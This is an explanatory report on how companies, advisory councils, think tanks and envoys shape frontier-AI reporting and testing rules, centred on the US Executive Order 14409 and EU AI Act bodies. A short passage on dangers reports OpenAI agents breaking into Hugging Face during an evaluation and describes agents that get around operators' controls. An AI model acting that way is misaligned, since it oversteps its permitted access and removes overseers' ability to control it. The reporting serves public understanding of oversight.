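# How industry and technical experts advise governments on frontier AI, and how reporting and testing rules are designed

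## What frontier models are and why governments seek outside advice on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Since 2023, governments have been writing rules for frontier models. Many of these rules require companies to tell the government what a model can do or let the government check for itself. To write them, officials rely on the companies that build the models and on a fairly small group of outside researchers.

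The category of frontier models has no fixed boundary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, calls the term a moving benchmark because it covers any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Last year's frontier model can therefore drop out of the category without changing. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, also define the frontier by capability and set no threshold for size or computing power. Such definitions work for scholars but are awkward in law, because a company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Legislators therefore usually substitute an amount of computation or a test score.

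The company that trains a frontier model is its developer (called a "provider" in EU law). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

Developers produce a model by training a neural network on vast quantities of text and other data. Software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until the outputs fit the examples. Later stages refine the model for particular kinds of work. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped produce.

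Engineers do not program a model's abilities by hand, so they cannot identify them by reading the code. Developers have to run evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, where its safeguards fail and what effects it might have. An evaluation may be a list of exam questions, a simulated computer network for the model to attack, or a comparison between novices with access to the model and novices with only the internet.

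How a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do. Most leading US models run on servers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can withdraw them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

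### The dangers behind the rules

Four security concerns recur in the rules, and the first is cyberattack. In early 2026 an Anthropic model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

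Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are an older worry. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Chemical risks are also hard to judge, because a method for making a useful compound may also work for a harmful one. Scale AI worked with US government testers to build a test of 600 questions that could serve either purpose, and ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the best model answered about 67% correctly, and that models mostly kept answering even when they had recognised that a question was ambiguous in this way. It is much harder to measure how far the need for materials and laboratory skill still holds an attacker back.

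Theft of models is partly a commercial matter, but it also undoes other precautions, because a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model and can remove its safeguards. A rival can also send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own "student" model to imitate the answers. This technique, called distillation, is routine in the industry, and disputes are about whether the owner of the "teacher" model agreed to it.

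Loss of human control is the least settled of the four. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In August, the independent evaluator METR described how OpenAI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own) had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The episode didn't meet the definition because people regained control, but it still led three US agencies to issue guidance in October on agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov summarised the guidance in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

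### Mythos and the turn to cyber capability

For its first year, the second Trump administration had little interest in testing and reporting rules for frontier models. On his first day in office, the president rescinded an order by Joe Biden that had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety and to report on those with potential military uses.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven partner organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before similar models spread. When Carlini and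 colleagues tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell quickly called the heads of major banks to Washington to warn them about the model, as Deb recounted in *What happened at Bessent-Powell talks?*. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that banks also feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. Within weeks the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, a reversal that Axios described in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. This led to Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which selects models for government review by their cyber capabilities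 alone, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Much of the evidence justified the alarm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take people 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders and no consequences for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3, so the danger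 was not limited to one company's models.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated two claims that the announcement had combined. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in turning known flaws into attacks, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on the model's ability to find flaws was less clear. Companies using it reported far more flaws than before, but they had also been given up to $100 million of free usage to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

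### The information problem

Mythos shows why officials cannot easily work out for themselves what frontier models can do. Anthropic had not set out to train a hacking model. Carlini and colleagues write that the hacking skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so even Anthropic learned of them by testing, and officials learned of them largely from Anthropic.

Outsiders also couldn't check much at first. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, and publishing them would have let attackers exploit them. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would later prove it had already had the details. Carlini and colleagues concede that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Epoch AI's assessment appeared on 11 June, nine days after the president signed the order, and several of its scores came from the developers'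 own publications.

A government that acts early may entrench a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." It is most acute just before a model's release, especially for open-weight models, because a finding that arrives a month late may be of no use. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

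The people who know a frontier model best usually have a stake in how it is regulated. A developer may play down a danger to avoid delay, or exaggerate one because calling a model too dangerous to sell can attract publicity and strict rules can burden smaller rivals more. Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. University researchers have less at stake in any one product, but they cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model to study it, and companies hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Some of that secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets or security.

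Governments have responded partly by building their own expertise. In the United States, the Commerce Department tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026 but is still better known by its older name. UK AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work for the British government and has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. The European Commission's AI Office provides expertise and also oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

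### What form a rule can take

What an outsider's advice can achieve depends on the kind of text it goes into.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The people and companies it names | The EU AI Act |
| Agency rule | A government agency, under powers from a statute | Those within reach of that statute | US export-control regulations |
| Executive order | The US president | Federal agencies; companies only indirectly | Executive Order 14409 |
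| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts with input from companies and others | Nobody by itself; signatories use it to show that they comply with the statute | The EU code of July 2025 |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody, as a rule | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 |

Presidents can issue executive orders quickly and revoke them just as quickly, as happened with Biden's order. Such orders also give outsiders little to rely on. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, states that it creates no right enforceable against the government and that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing.

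The table describes the law, and practice can differ. The Center for American Progress argues that the US review of new models is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order. The center is a critic of the administration, but a company deciding whether to volunteer would surely have noticed the timing too.

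A policy that a company writes for itself can also become the model for a legal duty on all its competitors. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, written policies that set out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. These frameworks were mostly voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have since begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

### Four roles for an outsider

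An adviser gives officials facts or opinions, and the officials decide what to do with them. For example, members of a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, commented on the October guidance about uncontrolled agents.

A drafter helps to write the rule. Order 14409 directs officials to design the review framework "with AI developers", which brings the companies close to drafting it. Outsiders often find it hard to tell drafting from advising. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent among the contributors to their report without separating those who supplied content from those who only commented. For the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft while an independent writing team kept full discretion over the text.

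A lobbyist presses for an outcome on their own behalf or a client's, whether or not anyone asked. Lobbyists don't always seek weaker oversight. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might want that because it is concerned about safety or because it would rather deal with one competent federal tester than with many state ones, and the request looks the same either way.

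A tester measures a model and reports the result. UK AISI does this from inside government, while Scale AI did it from outside. Scale AI's chemistry test also shaped what US officials would count as a risk, a kind of influence no lobbying register records.

Anthropic filled most of these roles in April 2026. It tested its own model and had been briefing US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. In the same announcement, it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, promised recommendations on security practice that might extend to standards for regulated industries, and invited other AI companies to help set industry standards. White House officials soon briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for the order. Anthropic was also a supplier, charging $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to Mythos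 Preview and $125 per million tokens of output once the free credits ended. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk only weeks before.

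## Advisory councils, temporary officials and think tanks

Anthropic privately briefed US officials on Mythos Preview, and no law required those officials to hear from anyone else. Much other advice on AI comes through more formal arrangements, such as a council with a written task or an investor who joins the White House staff for part of the year. The rules for each arrangement determine how much the public learns about the advice and what an adviser with a financial stake must give up.

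### How an advisory council works

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of volunteer experts from outside the federal government. A report it finished in April 2024 followed the usual sequence. President Biden, who had appointed the members, asked them in Executive Order 14110, the AI order that Trump later rescinded, how AI might help research on major social and global problems. The council drafted a report, considered it at a publicly livestreamed meeting on 23 April, and published minutes (PCAST, 2024). FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* described nearly an hour of public discussion, followed by a unanimous vote to send the report to the White House. The report recommended, among other things, that agencies funding research require scientists to assess the risks of the AI they plan to use.

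An advisory council cannot make rules, and a president can ignore its reports or dissolve it. Its influence comes from giving busy officials worked-out proposals endorsed by respected people.

Those names are a poor guide to who wrote the reports. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* explains that subcommittees do most of PCAST's work. Staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepare the reports.

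### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industries were using government committees to get private access to officials. The act covers groups with outside members that the president or an agency sets up to get collective advice. Each group needs a charter that defines its task, and its members must represent a fair balance of views. The government must also guard against undue influence from special interests. The agency announces meetings in advance, lets the public attend, and makes minutes and working papers available. A federal official attends every meeting and can adjourn it.

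The act has large gaps. A subcommittee that reports to its parent council rather than directly to the government can usually meet in private. Committees can also close meetings that deal with classified material or trade secrets, both of which are common in frontier AI. The act doesn't apply when officials meet with several executives together, as long as they ask for individual opinions and don't seek the group's joint advice.

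Balance is probably the hardest requirement to enforce, because some judges have concluded that the act gives them no standard for measuring it. Ethics rules depend on how a member is classified. Members appointed for their personal expertise normally count as temporary government employees and must disclose their financial interests. Members appointed to represent an industry or a trade union are exempt from those rules, on the theory that everyone already knows which interests they represent.

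### Three American bodies

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defence. Members of Congress chose most of the 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and other commissioners came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The commission at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, held that the commission was an agency subject to freedom-of-information law. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings and records under the 1972 act. The government had argued that the commission couldn't be both an agency and an advisory committee, but McFadden held that Congress could impose both sets of duties. The commission then began holding public meetings, after more than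 a year of work and an interim report to Congress.

Its final report, in March 2021, supports both sides of the argument about industry members. The commissioners knew first-hand how far the government lagged in computing and technical staff, and Congress wrote some of their proposals into defence legislation. They also urged the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion, and several of them worked for companies that sell computing to researchers. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair without disclosing it publicly. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule, which suggests that the rules did not require public disclosure.

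The commission closed in 2021, but the National AI Advisory Committee is permanent because the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter establishes it. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members. The first 27, appointed in 2022, included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, executives from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, university researchers, and an official of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. This mix makes it harder for one industry to dictate the advice, but a committee with so many interests may also settle for recommendations that offend nobody.

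Even a permanent committee needs a president who will listen to it. In a draft report dated two days after Trump's second inauguration, NAIAC (2025) described its subjects, including American competitiveness and accountability for AI, as consistent with four priorities of the first Trump administration. The law that created the committee had already assigned it those subjects, so it was apparently trying to show the new president that its work matched his priorities.

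Executive Order 14110, rather than a dedicated statute, called for the Homeland Security Department's AI Safety and Security Board. The order relied on a law that lets the Homeland Security Secretary exempt advisory committees from the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act. In April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat even though it was one of the main developers of open-weight models.

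That November the department published a framework, developed with the board, that assigned voluntary responsibilities to cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators for keeping AI safe in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Having the chief executives on the board made their companies more likely to accept the framework, but it also meant that developers had helped decide what would be expected of them. There was little time to find out which effect was stronger, because on 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded Order 14110 and the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees.

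### PCAST under Trump

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it would have at most 24 members and provide "evidence-based recommendations". Trump named the first 13 members in March 2026.

| Background | Number | Appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Internet, software and cloud companies | 4 | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle) |
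| Chips and computers | 3 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell) |
| Venture capital and start-ups | 3 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), David Friedberg (agricultural technology), Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency and neurotechnology) |
| Nuclear energy | 2 | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| University science | 1 | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

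Industry has always had seats on PCAST, but earlier presidents filled them differently. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counts eight university scientists among the 15 people who served during Trump's first term. Only two of the seven from industry were chief executives, and the rest ran research or technology departments. According to Scientific American, 19 of the 28 members under Biden were academic researchers.

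A head of research knows how a system works and where it fails, while a chief executive knows more about what the company could afford to do and has a larger personal stake in the advice. Several of the new members have technical training (Su has a doctorate in electrical engineering), and a president may reasonably want advice from people who can commit their companies. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that the council's membership has historically reflected each president's priorities.

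The choice of PCAST members became more important in October 2026, when the White House task force on AI, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, decided at its first meeting to commission a PCAST report on AI risks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" among the report's subjects.

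The council looked poorly equipped for this. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had complained in March that it contained no biologist. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that it also lacked OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and anyone from Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic was on it either. The usual argument for industry members is that they know the technology best, but this applies only in part because the council lacked the companies with the most direct experience of models escaping control. Many of its members also led or invested in businesses that would bear the cost of strict safeguards. The institute's staff can bring in other experts, and Trump had 11 more places to fill.

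Trump doesn't seem to have chosen every adviser for technical expertise. In May he appointed former Attorney General Pam Bondi to a White House AI advisory panel. TRT World's *Trump appoints former Attorney General Pam Bondi to White House AI panel* described her job as coordinating between the government and technology executives.

### Special government employees

Outsiders can also join the government temporarily and help run policy. US law allows them to serve as special government employees, who work up to 130 days in any 12-month period, with or without pay. Only days worked count toward the limit, so an appointment can last much longer.

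David Sacks, a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures, held this status as Trump's "AI and crypto czar" and had far more direct power than a council member. During his tenure, the administration loosened Biden-era limits on sales of AI chips to China, and he helped shape the AI policy framework that the White House released in March 2026.

A criminal statute bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The government can waive the prohibition if it decides the interest is too small to affect the employee's integrity. Sacks sold some of his holdings and received two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest and said the job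 had cost him money. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

The case for such appointments is that few successful investors or engineers would give up their careers for a government salary, and that people who left the industry years ago know little about current models. Waivers let the government hire people who are still active in the industry. But a waiver doesn't remove the employee's financial interest, and outsiders have to trust the judgement of White House lawyers who work for the same president as the employee.

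In March 2026 Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reported that he would stay on as co-chair of PCAST, where he could advise on a wider range of technology, and would keep promoting the president's AI framework. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) identified Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the official continuing Sacks's work inside the White House. Sacks also helped delay Order 14409 that spring. In the autumn, Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* listed him as an outside participant in Clayton's task force, while he was still co-chairing the council that would write its report on risk.

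### Think tanks and funded fellows

Think tanks usually have no product to sell, and their staff can spend months on a question that an official has to settle in a week. But they have funders, and often a strong view of what the government should do.

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of defence work, had played a key role in drafting Order 14110. Politico relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND's proposals included the order's requirement that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training and testing. Earlier that year RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation's priorities included preventing AI catastrophes. Moskovitz had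 also invested in Anthropic.

RAND replied that its experts had advised policymakers at their request, which is its normal work, and that it protects its research from funders' influence. The reporting doesn't show that Open Philanthropy dictated the clause. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had served on the National Security Commission on AI and in the Biden White House, and he had worried about catastrophic risks long before the grants. It is unsurprising that a foundation with the same worries would want to fund him. The money probably affected how many people RAND had available to work on the subject more than it affected their conclusions.

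The secrecy is harder to defend, because companies that would have to file the reports, and critics who thought the clause too weak or too strong, had no public record of RAND's proposals to respond to. They learned of RAND's role six weeks after Biden signed the order. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that the government sets up or controls, so it does not apply to an institute that sends its own suggestions to the White House.

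Fellowships place experts directly in government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, pays for specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 that its fellows were working on AI policy for influential lawmakers. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also supported AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society. Horizon and the AAAS both said that funders did not control the fellows' work. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical staff, so an office without a fellow would probably rely on lobbyists' briefings or go without expertise. But even a funder that never speaks to the fellows influences which subjects get a specialist.

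### The EU's panel and forum

The EU AI Act separates independent experts from interested parties more strictly than US practice does. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for the Act's Scientific Panel based on their technical knowledge. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests are public.

The panel advises the AI Office on testing methods and on which models pose systemic risk, the act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can also issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a particular model presents a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate the model or classify it as one with systemic risk, which brings extra legal duties. The Commission doesn't have to do either, but an alert goes further than a PCAST report because it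 allows the Commission to use these legal powers.

Because the panel excludes company staff to stay independent, none of its members work on unreleased models. The act partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a provider.

Companies sit on the Advisory Forum alongside start-ups, academics and civil society groups. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies have permanent seats, as do the three European standards bodies. The forum meets at least twice a year, publishes an annual report, and can write opinions for the Commission and for the board of national governments that helps apply the act. Businesses can use the forum to explain why a rule would be unworkable, and other members can disagree.

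### The dispute over Jim Hagemann Snabe

The Commission also appoints individual special advisers, and those appointments have fewer built-in checks. On 3 June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as its Special Envoy for Industrial AI. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he advises on data centres, chips and large language models, and on how innovation fits with EU law. The Commission said it chose him for his more than 25 years in the industry, experience it said it could not readily find among its own staff.

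Commission rules require whoever appoints a special adviser to ensure the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. Snabe suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai but remained chairman of Siemens. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, also lists Snabe's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and at Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry.

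Siemens had lobbied on the AI Act itself. Világgazdaság's *Von der Leyen nevezte ki, most fél Brüsszel ellene fordult* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, calls the company one of the main supporters of a change that exempts products covered by EU machinery rules from some of the act's requirements. EU legislators adopted the change that summer. Siemens also belongs to European Tech Creators, a new lobby group that wants to meet Commission President Ursula von der Leyen every quarter.

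Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish its conflict-of-interest assessment. The Commission maintained that Snabe's Siemens post created no conflict. A spokesman said that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). This doesn't answer the question about his interests, though it fairly describes many industry advisers. Another spokesman gave no details when reporters asked about the risks (Agence Europe, 2026, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*). The Commission also argued that anyone could scrutinise Snabe's advice because his report would be public, but it refused to release several documents about how it had chosen him.

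On 10 June, four campaign groups asked for the removal of the EU's industrial AI envoy in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026). They got no reply, so they turned to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that she opened a narrow inquiry on 10 September, asking the Commission to answer the letter by 29 September.

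By November the inquiry had extended to the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page dated 12 November, covers the alleged conflict of interest. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy* reports that Anjinho is examining whether the Commission properly identified, assessed and managed any conflict. It adds that her office needs to study Commission documents and may interview staff.

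Snabe delivered his recommendations on 30 November, four months early. They include ten large initiatives. StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI* lists simpler rules and certification of AI models among the measures meant to speed up these initiatives. According to cash.ch's *KI-Sonderbeauftragte der EU-Kommission will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen*, Siemens campaigns for simpler EU rules and does business in some of the sectors he singled out. Snabe denied a conflict of interest and said he knew how to keep his responsibilities separate.

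The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open when Snabe handed over the document, and she had made no finding. She can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but cannot cancel an appointment. In 2015 her predecessor found that the Commission had failed to deal with conflict-of-interest concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. The Commission is studying Snabe's proposals and will review progress in March 2027, the month his term ends.

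## Direct consultation with leading developers: the US pre-release review of 2026

When the White House prepared its rules for reviewing frontier models in 2026, officials dealt directly with a few companies, mostly in private. This was less open than the Snabe case, which involved a named adviser with a published task. The work produced Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, and a framework for putting it into practice. The order is public, but only officials and the companies they chose to brief have access to the framework.

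### Drafting the order

White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the end of April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The officials had not yet decided how extensive the oversight would be. One option, which the New York Times reported and Axios summarised on 5 May, was a working group of technology executives and officials that would design the oversight process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

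The signed order does not create a working group. Such a group would probably have been subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, unlike separate conversations with companies.

By 8 May the milder approach was ahead. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would not require government approval for new models. On 20 May, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, added that the draft put off deciding what should happen if the vetting found a problem. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but the text soon leaked. According to PPC Land (2026), a seven-page draft had been circulating within the administration and among selected industry representatives, and Politico published it on 22 May. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* drew on a copy from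 someone familiar with the negotiations.

The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, an industry source asked why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, normally the work of NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The source also wondered whether a company that had given a model to the US government could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

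### The postponement of 21 May

Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May in front of technology executives. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand because, he told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Those remarks are on the record, but accounts of the night before come from unnamed sources. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the former AI czar, each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that the three, with help from officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk denied the reports about his role.

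Both outlets describe lobbying against the order, but it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation, so the calls may only have confirmed what he already thought. Details also changed as other outlets repeated them. Axios attributed the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed source, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) presents the same words as something Sacks reportedly said.

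The industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor, and Anthropic publicly welcomed a nearly identical text twelve days later. Both took these positions even though they would have had to submit models more often than Meta or xAI. They may have believed the review was necessary. They may also have preferred a process they could help design to sudden interventions, and they were already letting the Commerce Department test their models.

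### The signed order

On 1 June Trump attended a small White House meeting about the order's next steps, according to a Politico report cited by The Washington Times (2026). He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

The order differed little from the May draft. It cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists. It also gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations, whereas the draft had gone directly to the director of NIST. The draft already included the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement, so the objectors did not gain it by delaying the order.

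Politico called the shorter window the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called it a minor win. He wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document.

The cut to 30 days is the clearest change that followed the companies' objections. It went in the direction some of them wanted but stopped well short of 14 days. There is no public record of who chose the new number or why. The draft leaked only after Trump had postponed the signing, so people outside the consultations had less than two weeks to comment on it. By then some companies had been discussing the plans for a month.

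### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with other officials.

They first had to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how the government judged its model.

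The NSA is a natural choice for this because it defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. But the choice also gives one official much of the power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this a "dangerous precedent" that could let the government target companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Londoño still considered the order a step in the right direction.

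The NSA also has an interest in using the models it assesses. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both the order and the memorandum.

The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

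The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often say. It sets no limit on how long those partners can use a model before everyone else gets it, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can. Londoño complained that the order doesn't explain how the government will choose the partners.

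Section 3 does not specify what officials should do if they find a serious danger. It gives them no power to delay or refuse a release, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observed that the drafters had foreseen accusations of a back-door licensing scheme and answered them in the text. The drafters had good reason to expect such accusations, because some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new medicines.

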